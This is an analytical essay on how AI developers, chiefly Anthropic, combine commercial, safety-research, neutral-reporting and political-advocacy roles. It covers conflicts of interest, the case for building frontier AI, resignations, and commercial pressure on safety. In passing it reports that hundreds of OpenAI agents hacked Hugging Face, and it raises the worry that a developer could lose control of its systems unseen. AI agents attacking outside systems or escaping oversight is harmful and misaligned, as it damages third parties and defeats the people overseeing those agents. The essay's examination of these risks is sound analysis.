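# Conflicts between the commercial, safety and advocacy roles of AI developers

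## The four roles and what it means for them to conflict

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. They also study how those models could cause harm, publish some of what they learn, and campaign over the laws that should apply to them. They have therefore become a main source of facts about a technology that they sell and whose regulation they are trying to shape. Anthropic, a San Francisco company founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, does all of this under its own name. It sells the Claude models, and its leaders have long held that AI could bring enormous benefits and could also go catastrophically wrong.

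In December 2025 the AI policy writer Anton Leicht, in *Anthropic Against Itself*, explained why a developer might not be able to keep combining these roles. Critics had attacked Anthropic's credibility over each of three events in quick succession. The company had backed SB 53, a California law that requires more transparency from frontier developers. Its co-founder Jack Clark had described a strategy of making frontier systems more transparent and then using the findings to call for further policy. Anthropic had also published a detailed account of a cyber-espionage campaign that hackers ran through Claude Code, its programming tool.

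Leicht thought most of the suspicion was misplaced. Someone who believes a technology is dangerous will expect more information to strengthen the case for regulating it, and so has no need to scaremonger. He worried instead about one company combining the roles. A record of fighting for contested laws makes people less likely to believe a company when it reports a near miss. Its support for a bill can count as the industry's support only if its positions stay close to the industry's. And if it keeps more distance from the White House than its competitors do, it loses influence over everything else it wants. Leicht called the roles intellectually consistent, roughly what one would expect of someone who believed in the promise of AI and feared the risks. But he judged it a tactical mistake to play all of them at once while AI politics was growing more factional, and he wanted Anthropic to cut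 back on its political work.

### The roles

A *commercial developer* trains models and sells access to them. Anthropic, for example, listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Leicht takes this role as given because a company that falls behind the frontier soon becomes irrelevant to the conversation.

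A *safety researcher* looks for ways models can fail or do damage, and for ways to prevent it. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, for example, stress-tests models to find the limits of what they can do.

A *neutral authority* is a source whose factual reports people accept even when they disagree about policy. The cyber-espionage report was an attempt to fill this role, and so are the company's regular data on how people use Claude at work. A company can fill the role only if other people grant it. Leicht values it above the other roles because of warning shots, which are smaller harms or near misses that reveal a larger danger early enough to act on. It is hard for outsiders to establish that AI was behind an attack, but the developer has the usage records. The developer also has some commercial reason not to raise false alarms. Leicht expects the role to matter more if laboratories start keeping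 their strongest models for internal use, where nobody else can see them.

A *political advocate* tries to change what governments do. This role can involve both policy advocacy and partisan positioning. Policy advocacy is arguing for or against particular laws or rules, as Anthropic (2025) did that September when it endorsed SB 53 while saying it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state ones. Partisan positioning is conduct that audiences read as taking a side between the parties, or for or against an administration, so a company can do it without meaning to. Anthropic drew attention in Washington for hiring several former Biden administration officials, although Leicht points out that other laboratories had made such hires under less scrutiny.

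Leicht counts the roles a little differently: developer, neutral authority, policy advocate and "political renegade", which refers to Anthropic's distance from the Trump administration. He includes safety research under neutral authority, but the two are worth separating because commercial interests can affect which experiments a company runs and which results it releases, before the question of public trust arises. "Renegade" also fits only one company, while partisan positioning covers firms that move close to an administration as well as those that keep away. When Leicht wrote, Anthropic had not yet lost any government contracts because of that distance. By October 2026, the Pentagon had stopped using its products after a dispute over military uses of Claude.

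The roles are harder to separate inside a company than in theory. In March 2026 Anthropic created the Anthropic Institute, which combines the Frontier Red Team with its teams on economics and the social effects of AI, and promised that the Institute would report "candidly" on what the company learns. Anthropic announced at the same time that it was expanding its Public Policy team, which works on subjects where the company has "defined priorities and perspectives", such as export controls and model transparency. The two teams have separate heads, but the Institute's is Jack Clark, whose remarks about turning transparency into policy had caused one of the rows a few months earlier.

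### The companies and the legal forms they use

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, a type of for-profit company that Delaware created in 2013. Directors of an ordinary company owe their duty to the company, but directors of a public benefit corporation must balance investors' interest in profit against the interests of the people the company affects and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic's purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, and OpenAI's is that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity. Enforcement is weak, as CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* (2026) shows. The company must report on its progress at least every two years, but no law requires an independent audit. Shareholders may sue the company for neglecting its purpose only if they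 hold, alone or as a group, at least 2 per cent or $2 million of the stock, and courts have decided very few such cases.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints four of the company's seven directors. Under OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, the board must consider only the mission, not shareholders, on questions of safety and security.

The mix of roles differs from company to company. Anthropic holds all four openly. OpenAI builds models and publishes safety research, but the best-known political money connected with it has come from its people. Capital Brief's *Anthropic donates USD20m to US political group backing AI regulation* traces the group Leading the Future to executives of OpenAI and of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, combines research and product development inside a conventional corporation. Google's old motto, "Don't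 Be Evil", appeared in its 2004 investor prospectus but, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, was never legally binding. Meta, the owner of Facebook, is also a conventional corporation, and it develops AI alongside a huge advertising business. A California State Senate press release on SB 53 lists Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic among the developers that have made voluntary commitments to safety testing, so all four companies have taken on at least part of the safety role.

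Leading the Future is a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise unlimited sums from companies, unions and individuals and spend unlimited sums on elections. JURIST's *Citizens United and PACs* explains that a super PAC may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Super PACs appeared in 2010, after two court rulings struck down earlier limits, and they must disclose their donors, as PBS reported when the first ones formed. A 501(c)(4), named after a section of the tax code, is a non-profit that may lobby without limit. It may also campaign in elections as long as campaigning is not its primary activity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (2025). An ordinary charity, under section 501(c)(3), may not campaign at all.

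The two forms can work side by side. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million (Anthropic, 2026) to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that Republican and Democratic strategists founded together. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) reported that the group has ties to two super PACs, one for each party. On the other side, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported that Leading the Future planned to spend $125 million that year on electing people who favour lighter regulation.

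Much of this money concerns preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. California and other states have passed AI laws while Congress has been slow to act, so a federal statute that displaced those laws and put little in their place would leave developers with fewer rules. Public First Action opposes preemption unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards. Views on preemption do not strictly follow party lines. One candidate the group backs, Marsha Blackburn, is a Republican running for governor of Tennessee who opposed an attempt in Congress to bar states from passing AI laws.

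Anthropic called these policies non-partisan, but Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) opened by reporting that the company would spend the money backing candidates, and the Bloomberg Government headline was much the same. When Anthropic (2026) gave a second $20 million in July, five months after this coverage, it stated that neither gift could be used to influence any candidate's election.

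### Conflict, bias, dishonesty, hypocrisy

Medicine has a well-developed account of conflicts of interest. The US Institute of Medicine, an advisory body, defines a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgment about a primary interest. The primary interest is the welfare of whoever relies on the judgment, such as patients or the readers of a study. Typical secondary interests are money, friendship and career.

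The definition describes a situation, so a person can have a conflict of interest without having done anything wrong. *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* makes this point explicitly. A judge who owns shares in the company on trial, for example, has a conflict of interest even if the ruling is flawless.

Suppose that a developer's own staff are testing whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and that a bad result would delay a profitable release. The conflict exists before they run the first test. They would be biased if they stopped looking a little early or interpreted an ambiguous result favourably, perhaps without noticing. *Conflicts of Interest in Nutrition* describes bias as an inclination to favour certain viewpoints or ways of weighing the evidence. They would be dishonest if they knew the model had failed and reported that it had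 passed. A company would be hypocritical if it urged its rivals to hold back dangerous models and then released one itself, even if all its published test reports were accurate.

Charges of conflict, bias, dishonesty and hypocrisy each need different evidence. A share register is enough to show a conflict. Bias usually shows up only in comparison, for instance when outsiders test the same model and get worse results. Proving dishonesty requires knowing what people believed at the time, and proving hypocrisy requires comparing their public statements with their later conduct. Evidence that developers profit from a claim is therefore not enough to prove that they are lying.

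Researchers disagree about whether a conviction can itself create a conflict of interest. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* treats a researcher's training, career and personal interest in a subject as part of being a researcher, while *Conflicts of Interest in Nutrition* counts a person's own beliefs among the secondary interests. On the first, narrower view, an Anthropic scientist who fears AI has no more of a conflict than an oncologist who hates cancer, and the main concern is employees' equity, which NPR puts at an estimated $232 billion across the company's 5,300 employees. That view seems right for individuals but less so for the organisation, because the $40 million the company has put behind a set of policies makes its position closer to a stake than a belief.

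The medical model also fits AI developers imperfectly. A drug company's money usually creates pressure for a favourable verdict on the drug. An AI developer has a reason to play down danger when selling its models and a reason to play it up when campaigning on policy. Alarm may even help sales, since a frightening model is also an impressive one. Readers therefore can't tell which way to correct for a conflict just from knowing that it exists. Leicht adds that correcting for it can push a company towards more alarming releases. It is also not always clear which interest is primary. For a test report or a public warning, the primary interest is that of the people relying on it. For the company as a whole, public benefit corporation law requires directors to balance profit and purpose without ranking them, and only OpenAI's clause on safety and security puts one first.

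### Three meanings of "consistent"

Questions about Anthropic's consistency are sometimes about whether its beliefs can all be true. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and that its makers could lose control of it. He argues that refusing to build it gives up the benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless, so Anthropic looks for "a middle way". He acknowledges that when the company informs the public about risks or lobbies for regulation, it is accused of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture (regulation that serves the regulated firms at the public's expense).

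These beliefs are consistent if the size of the danger depends on how people build the technology. Amodei (2026) says that it does in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He also admits that although a leading company can pull its rivals towards safer practices with more force, being ahead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that the strategy only makes sense if good engineering and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. This is a serious objection, but he is disputing a premise rather than showing that the beliefs are inconsistent.

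Even if an organisation's beliefs are coherent, it may not be able to do all the jobs well. Leicht notes that published safety research can reveal a company's methods and that usage data can show competitors which markets to target. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that when a safety decision hurts profits, the share price will react and investors will have reason to apply pressure. Amodei answers that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue, or part of its lead, for the sake of its mission. The only way to judge between these views is to examine the company's record.

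Whether people believe a company depends on the listeners as much as on the company. Leicht argues that people in a polarised setting want to know a speaker's allegiance and motives, and that playing different roles for different audiences can make them mistrust everything the speaker says afterwards. A firm could hold coherent beliefs, perform each role honestly, and still find its reports discounted.

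The reception of *We Must Pace the Frontier* is an example. In September 2026, Amodei called for slower growth in AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up, which was consistent with his earlier statements about risk. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that others saw a marketing ploy ahead of the share offering or a proposal that was far too weak, and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* saw a scheme to hold back China. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and granted for the sake of argument that his concern was genuine. Karpf still objected, because Amodei's company was winning that race and was telling investors about a $30 trillion market. Proof of Amodei's sincerity would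 not answer this objection, which is about who gets to set the pace.

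## The case for building a technology one believes may be catastrophic

Amodei's "middle way" rests on an argument that Anthropic has made since its early years. A short version appears in Claude's constitution, which sets out how the company's models should think and behave. In an early text of the constitution, quoted by the Hacker News commenter kouteiheika in December 2025, Anthropic admits that it is in a peculiar position because it is developing a technology it considers potentially among the most dangerous in history. It calls this "a calculated bet" and reasons that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it would rather have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier than leave it to developers who care less about safety. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the longer version.

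Anthropic's bet depends on five claims: powerful AI will arrive whether or not Anthropic builds it; what the leading developers do affects how things turn out; a cautious company can change their conduct only if it is a leading developer itself; it needs a great deal of revenue to remain one; and the good it does in that position outweighs the harm it does by speeding up AI development. If only the claim about revenue is false, Anthropic could still justify building models, but not selling them on the present scale. If any of the others is false, the case for building them fails as well.

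### Whether powerful AI is coming regardless

Anthropic's case in 2023 was mostly technical. The computing power used to train the largest models was growing about tenfold a year. Researchers had found "scaling laws", regularities that let them predict how much a model would improve with more computation and data. Models had already overcome several supposed barriers, such as logical reasoning. Training one still cost far less than the Hubble telescope, so spending had plenty of room to grow. The company said it might prefer a transition spread over centuries but had to prepare for the outcome it expected.

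This forecast has held up well. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain and a critic of the race, observes in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that AI went from chatbots in 2024 to proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. But the forecasters also contributed to this progress. By Anthropic's own account, members of its founding team developed the scaling laws in 2019 and then led the training of GPT-3, the OpenAI model that showed what scale could do. Critics therefore call the claim self-fulfilling, because each company keeps going in the expectation that the others will, which confirms the others' expectations.

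The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio makes a version of this charge in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). Each American company, he writes, believes it must get there first because only it will use the technology morally, and all of them say the same about China. He rejects both arguments because he thinks no company and neither country is ready to build AI safely. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology* similarly faults Amodei for in effect committing to the race on the grounds that others would go ahead regardless.

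Anthropic's defenders answer that no company can end the race by leaving it. One early investor has argued that well-known AI founders raise money easily, and that venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the start if he and like-minded donors had refused. Chinese start-ups have also produced competitive models, as The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) notes, so even a halt by every American company might only slow AI development.

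The claim that AI is coming regardless is close to true for any one company if the others' behaviour is fixed, but much weaker for the leading companies as a group, at least as a claim about timing, because they are the ones building it. Its strength therefore depends largely on whether each company could stop or slow down on condition that the others did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in September 2026 that his company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, which suggests that some of the racing comes from mistrust rather than from a wish to win whatever the consequences. Some also comes from the law, as the Irish Times reported that the companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed among themselves to pause. Joe Benton, who had just left Anthropic's safety team, makes the same point in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026).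 Governments can change antitrust law, so this part of the inevitability is a policy choice.

### What the leading developers can change

The value of a careful developer depends on how hard alignment is, meaning how hard it is to get an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Anthropic described three possibilities. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are largely sufficient, and the company matters less because catastrophe is unlikely whoever builds the systems. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is a real possibility that a large scientific effort could avert. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, and nobody should build one. Anthropic's job would then be to collect evidence that safety techniques do not work and to "sound the alarm". The company also committed to acting as though the pessimistic case might be true until it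 had good evidence otherwise.

The bet therefore succeeds mainly in the intermediate case, where estimates diverge most. The blogger Scott Alexander, who has become the best-known defender of safety-minded people staying in the race, puts the overall chance of doom at 25 per cent. Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, reproduces an exchange in which Alexander gives a really well-executed version of the companies' plan a better than 90 per cent chance of working. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, answers that he finds it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months. Mowshowitz sees several ways the risk could exceed 90 per cent. For instance, the laboratories might have a workable method and botch it, or they might succeed at alignment and still have no survivable plan for what to do with the resulting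 systems. If he is right, one firm's good conduct achieves very little.

Critics on AI safety research forums cannot find any account of how Anthropic would establish that it was in the pessimistic case, or of what it would do next. The company's calls in autumn 2026 for slower progress were a kind of alarm, but it has kept training stronger models, and critics still want to know how bad the evidence would have to be before it stopped.

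### Why from the front?

Anthropic gave four reasons for doing safety research on the largest models. First, the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level. Second, some safety methods work only on large models. One is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge between them. Third, researchers need to see how a method's effects change as models grow. Fourth, if large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of it will have to come from large models. The company admitted that this research might also speed up the development of the systems it feared.

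These are good reasons to have access to frontier models, but weaker reasons to own and sell them. METR, the independent organisation Benton was about to join, assesses the companies' systems without building its own, and it investigated the incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. But outsiders depend on what a company lets them see. Benton warns that a developer could lose control of its systems without the public knowing, and Bengio concedes that insiders have vastly more information and resources. As long as that is true, only insiders can find out some things.

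Anthropic's other reason for being at the front is to influence rivals, which it expects to copy a competitor they respect. Andy Matuschak, in his notes on *Core views*, found no explanation of why other laboratories would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work. Some evidence has since emerged that they do. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the development of stronger models to safeguards, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three are based on testing models for dangerous capabilities and tightening precautions as those capabilities appear.

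The sequence is suggestive, but the others might have done the same anyway, since the British government was asking developers for policies of this sort in the run-up to its AI safety summit in November 2023. A company can also copy another's written policy without behaving the same way. Benton thinks competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face one partly through luck. The rivals have also diverged on at least one costly position, since OpenAI stopped supporting export controls on chips while Anthropic continued to back them.

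If other developers imitate the leader, they may also imitate its weaker practices. In a list of complaints that Mowshowitz reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin says Anthropic was the first company to write a separate and weaker "frontier compliance framework" that contains nothing binding on how a developer uses its models internally.

Anthropic seems to have changed its view of how close to the frontier it needs to be. It trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not begin releasing it to the public until the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, and others who had spoken to Amodei came away believing that the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier. Forum critics say that this policy ended with Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and that Anthropic never properly acknowledged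 the change. Some employees reply that not advancing the frontier was a strategic priority at the time but never an explicit commitment. According to Calvin's list, Anthropic's line by autumn 2026 was that "you can't do safety from second place".

The reasons given in 2023 do not justify the large move from second place to first. A company slightly behind the leaders could study nearly all the same failures. One forum critic suggests that it could also stay in business by competing on how pleasant its products are to use. The best argument for being first is that customers, officials and rivals listen to the leader, but there is little evidence about this influence.

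A leading company also has an option besides racing or becoming irrelevant. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving proposes that one frontier company stop its capability research on terms it defines for itself, and move the staff to alignment and products. It would invite other companies and governments to join and help strengthen the terms, and would resume training if nobody followed. The most it could lose is the ground its rivals gained in the meantime. Irving acknowledges that this would be hard, because the company would have to judge whether the others were really responding, and companies seldom act on such ambiguous evidence. Still, a company that is serious about gaining influence by staying at the frontier has to explain why it would not give up some of its lead this way.

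### Revenue, and what it can be made to justify

Few people dispute that staying at the frontier of AI development is expensive. Calvin counts $500 billion in deals for computing power among Anthropic's commitments. The objection is that the need for money can bias the people who have to judge whether the bet is still a good one. Matuschak found no discussion in *Core views* of the incentives of founders, funders, employees or the organisation itself, all of whom would be under strong pressure to accelerate.

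Jay Bailey reports in *Jay Bailey's Shortform* that when he made a commitment to guard against the financial pull of a frontier company he was applying to, the job immediately became far less attractive to him. The money had influenced him without his noticing, even though he had no offer and lived well below his means. This is one man's introspection, but he had no reason to flatter himself, and he now recommends the same precaution to anyone who joins such a company to reduce the risk of extinction.

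Another worry is that "we must stay at the front" can justify almost anything. If the company does good only by being at the front, the same argument supports whatever keeps it there, such as a larger data centre, an earlier release or a looser rule. kouteiheika mockingly quoted the "calculated bet" passage and asked how work with the Pentagon and the defence contractor Palantir served safety. Calvin's list includes in-house chip design, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a revision of the Responsible Scaling Policy that dropped unilateral promises to slow down or stop.

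Amodei replied with his own list, which includes Anthropic's support for SB 53, unusually aggressive filters on biological questions, the delayed release of its Mythos model, the clash with the Pentagon, the refusal to sell to companies based in China, and a gift of 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund. He granted that a cynic could find an ulterior motive for each. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices involved substantial sacrifices, though he thinks circumstances forced the company into several of them.

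The list does show that Anthropic will not do just anything to stay ahead. But it was still at the front after each of those sacrifices, so they cannot show what it would do if a safeguard threatened that position. Before joining in 2021, one employee wrote down events that would make him resign, and he later added others, including a severe or wilful violation of the scaling policy. He also resolved not to count his pay or his pledged donations as a reason to stay. Other forum users asked him what would count as a violation if the company could rewrite the policy whenever it became too burdensome. This is a real problem, because employees have little to hold the company to if it can change the policy.

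Buterin objects to this kind of reasoning. As he describes it, Alexander's fallback plan is for the "good" companies to build dangerous AI as fast as they can, use their lead to make it safer, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin says this plan is much gentler in tone than the openly jingoistic case for American dominance but nearly identical in practice, because both conclude that "we" are the good people and should therefore accelerate.

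*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Ben Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply that racing was never his first choice. He would prefer a pause that everyone agrees to, including governments, or failing that, a pause among the most safety-minded companies. This answer is fair in principle, but in practice a company that intends to race only as a last resort has to show how hard it tried the alternatives. It can easily predict that its rivals will refuse to pause, and it is convenient for the company to believe that they will.

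### An illustrative sum

Even someone who accepts the argument so far has to weigh the good Anthropic does against how much it speeds up AI development. The numbers below are invented to show how that comparison works, and are not estimates.

Suppose that the risk of catastrophe would be 10 per cent without Anthropic, and that its research and example cut this to 9 per cent by making other developers more careful. But Anthropic is also one more strong competitor, so powerful AI arrives sooner and the world has less time to prepare. The company reduces the overall risk only if this acceleration adds less than one percentage point. If it adds 1.5 points, the risk rises to 10.5 per cent, and everyone would have been safer without the company.

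The general formula is

final risk = baseline − influence + acceleration

so Anthropic does good if its influence is worth more than its acceleration costs, and harm if it is worth less. The size of the baseline does not decide the question. People who put the danger at 5 per cent and at 50 per cent could agree that the company helps, or agree that it hurts. A frightening estimate of the overall risk is therefore no argument for or against working there until someone adds a view about the other two quantities.

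Nobody has measured Anthropic's influence on other developers or the risk it adds by accelerating AI. Measuring the influence would require knowing what OpenAI and Google would have done had Anthropic's founders never left OpenAI. Measuring the added risk would require knowing how many months sooner powerful AI arrives because of Anthropic and how much risk each lost month adds. If each month adds a quarter of a point, the good and bad outcomes above differ only in whether Anthropic brings powerful AI forward by two months or six. The difficulty of alignment also matters. If there is an even chance that safety work makes no difference, influence would have to reduce risk by two points in the other half of cases to average one, while acceleration might add risk in all of them.

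Arguments on the forums are mostly about these two quantities, even when they sound like arguments about character. One defender of working at the frontier thinks people greatly overvalue small delays, and asks how much time anyone would have to save to make it worth leaving the work to those who do not care. A critic answers that a company that admits arms races are bad but joins one anyway should be very sure that it has to, and puts the chance that it has to at less than half. Mowshowitz is certain that racing burns valuable time, but is willing to "talk price" about how much time and how valuable it is. A company can cite published policies as evidence of its influence, but the time lost to racing leaves no comparable record.

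### Whether to work there

This argument reached a wide audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who trained new models at Anthropic and had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that this was not a marketing stunt and that executives sounded calmer in the press than in private. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the post had more than 115 million views within about a day. Coxon still held equity in OpenAI, but he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested. Giving up that money makes him hard to dismiss as someone trying to raise the share price.

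His account of Anthropic resembles the critics' view of the bet. Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026) quotes him as saying that many people at OpenAI have not grasped the stakes, while those at Anthropic understand them well but believe that nobody else will act responsibly. He called entering the endgame on that basis a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch "from a private company's Slack". He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would have to cut corners later. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped to justify pushing ahead.

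The remark about Slack raises an objection that the calculation above cannot resolve. Even if Anthropic lowers the risk from 10 per cent to 9.5, a few thousand employees are taking part in a gamble with everyone's lives, and the rest of the world has not agreed to it.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within hours that Coxon was right. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his personal estimate that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade is above 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and was not clearly on track to have one. His colleague Samuel Marks added that concern generally rises with seniority. In a follow-up quoted by Financial Express, Hubinger said he considered the risk from present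 models low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from AI systems that improve themselves, a process that was happening faster than the company had expected.

Hubinger's reasons for staying at Anthropic have to be pieced together. He thinks the company is making an honest effort and that the worst danger still lies ahead, so there is time for the work to matter. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), which he adapted from a document for colleagues, he judged most current models to be pretty well aligned and explained why he remained very worried about later ones. He has also said that part of his team's job is to find places where Anthropic may be making a mistake about safety, which would be hard to do as well from outside. Benton, whom Hubinger managed, vouches for his sincerity and points out that he worked on these problems long before there was money in them.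 This evidence doesn't establish that staying is right, but it makes the simplest explanation, that he stays for the money and exaggerates the danger for effect, hard to believe.

Bengio addressed his appeal of 8 October to the researchers he had trained and to those who had trained on his work. He began by admitting that for years he had played down warnings about AI because he wanted to go on doing work he loved. He said he was not judging those who stay, and granted that they have real reasons. But he argued that anyone who truly puts safety first should leave, because safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of releasing the next model. He cited Coxon's description of the mood among former colleagues, who had accepted that the race was happening and focused on making their own part of it as safe as they could.

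Bengio was also recruiting them for LawZero, a Montreal non-profit he founded that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work, but he wrote that it lacked time and people. Recruiting while warning gives him a conflict of interest in the sense defined earlier, though a mild and open one.

Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, takes the harder line that taking part in building the technology is wrong whatever its overall effects. She told the podcaster Liron Shapira in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic* that nobody can be serious about safety and work at Anthropic. She called Joe Carlsmith a sellout for joining the company. Carlsmith had spent years at the funder Open Philanthropy, where he led a team that examined the case for worrying about powerful AI.

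Alexander's essay *Against SURA* was a response to this mood. SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", is his name for the view that safety-minded companies should halt regardless of what their rivals do next, and that safety-minded employees should quit regardless of their job. As Mowshowitz summarises it, Alexander supports working for a global pause but thinks it will probably fail. He argues that the outcome would then depend on how many people inside the companies cared about alignment, and mass resignations would have removed them. Defenders of Anthropic on the forums had made the same point about hiring, arguing that if everyone who worries about AI refuses to work on it, the main result is a workforce that worries less, and any delay is a smaller effect.

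Mowshowitz accepts much of this argument against a total walkout but rejects it for individual departures. He thinks that people who leave major laboratories while raising the alarm obviously help, and events in the weeks after Coxon's resignation partly support this. Employees at Anthropic told one another that Coxon had only made the group chat public. The Irish Times spoke to a dozen staff across several companies, and six said that some workers were now urging top executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed. Concern had been rising since the Hugging Face incident in July, however, so the resignation does not account for all of this pressure.

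It also matters what job a person leaves. Coxon had been making models more capable, so his departure slightly reduced the labour going into the race. If Hubinger's whole team left, Anthropic would lose the people most likely to notice that something was wrong, and could go on training models without them. Bengio does not distinguish between these cases in his appeal, which is much more persuasive for the first. Benton left the safety team but kept using what he knew at METR, where he went to show that independent checks on the companies are possible.

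## How commercial pressure acts on safety commitments

Money can both support and weaken a safety commitment. Revenue pays for the staff and computing power that safety work needs, and others listen to a successful company. But customers can leave, and every week of extra testing gives rivals a chance to win them over. Jacob Coxon feared that competition would eventually force Anthropic to cut corners on safety.

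### What revenue buys and what a delay costs

Careful development is expensive, and can cost more than a small laboratory could afford. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic estimated that protecting a dangerous model from theft by criminals and other non-state attackers would occupy 5 to 10 per cent of its employees. It has since hired the consultancy Accenture as an outside evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*.

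Success may also give a developer influence over its rivals. Amodei says that when recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This only works for an employer that competes with its rivals for the same people. Zvi Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some candidates cite the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead the other companies to overestimate how much it matters to recruits.

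In February 2025, members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help people make biological weapons. A delay could have hurt the company commercially, because rivals were rushing out their own models and he was closing a funding round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, recounts that he ordered more tests anyway, a decision he called painful. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less powerful than it had feared, and the company released it slightly late.

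A week's delay probably sets an AI developer back more now than it did in 2025. METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a one-week delay forgoes as much progress as a two-week delay did before, although the company loses ground only if its rivals keep advancing.

Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the Boeing 737 Max as a warning. Pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the aircraft's limitations, and people died. The article also argues that commercial rivals rarely hold back. Amodei did hold back over Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only for a few days, and the reassuring result tested him much less than a bad one would have.

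### When a supplier does too little

A company can underinvest in safety even without a close competitor. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a market where one supplier provides an AI model to several competing firms. The supplier first decides how much to spend on making the model safe, then bargains with each firm over a fee. Each firm then decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes, and finally the firms compete for consumers.

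In Tsoy's example, a group of travel agencies uses a chatbot that might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such advice damages the agencies' reputations, so they will pay more for a safer AI model. In the basic version of Tsoy's analysis, the supplier suffers no direct damage and gains from safety only through the fees.

A supplier can spend too little on safety even when it shares in the benefits. In an example with invented numbers, ten agencies use a model, and each splits its gains evenly with the supplier. If a dollar of safety training saves each agency 30 cents, it creates $3 of benefit. The supplier collects $1.50, so it spends the dollar. If the next dollar saves each agency 15 cents, it creates $1.50 of benefit, but the supplier would collect only 75 cents. It doesn't spend that dollar, even though the supplier and agencies together would have come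 out 50 cents ahead. The agencies would be willing to pay for the extra training together, but each negotiates its own fee after the supplier has decided how much to spend.

Dividing two of Tsoy's formulas shows how large the gap can be. Where the agencies pay by subscription and would do some safety training of their own in any case,

supplier's safety effort ÷ effort that is best for the industry's profit = φ^(1/(1 − ρ))

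The supplier's bargaining power, φ, runs from 0 to 1. So does ρ, which measures how well the supplier's general safety training carries over to each agency's particular use. If both are one half, the supplier does a quarter of what would be best for the industry. If φ is 1, the supplier captures the whole benefit and does all of what would be best for the industry.

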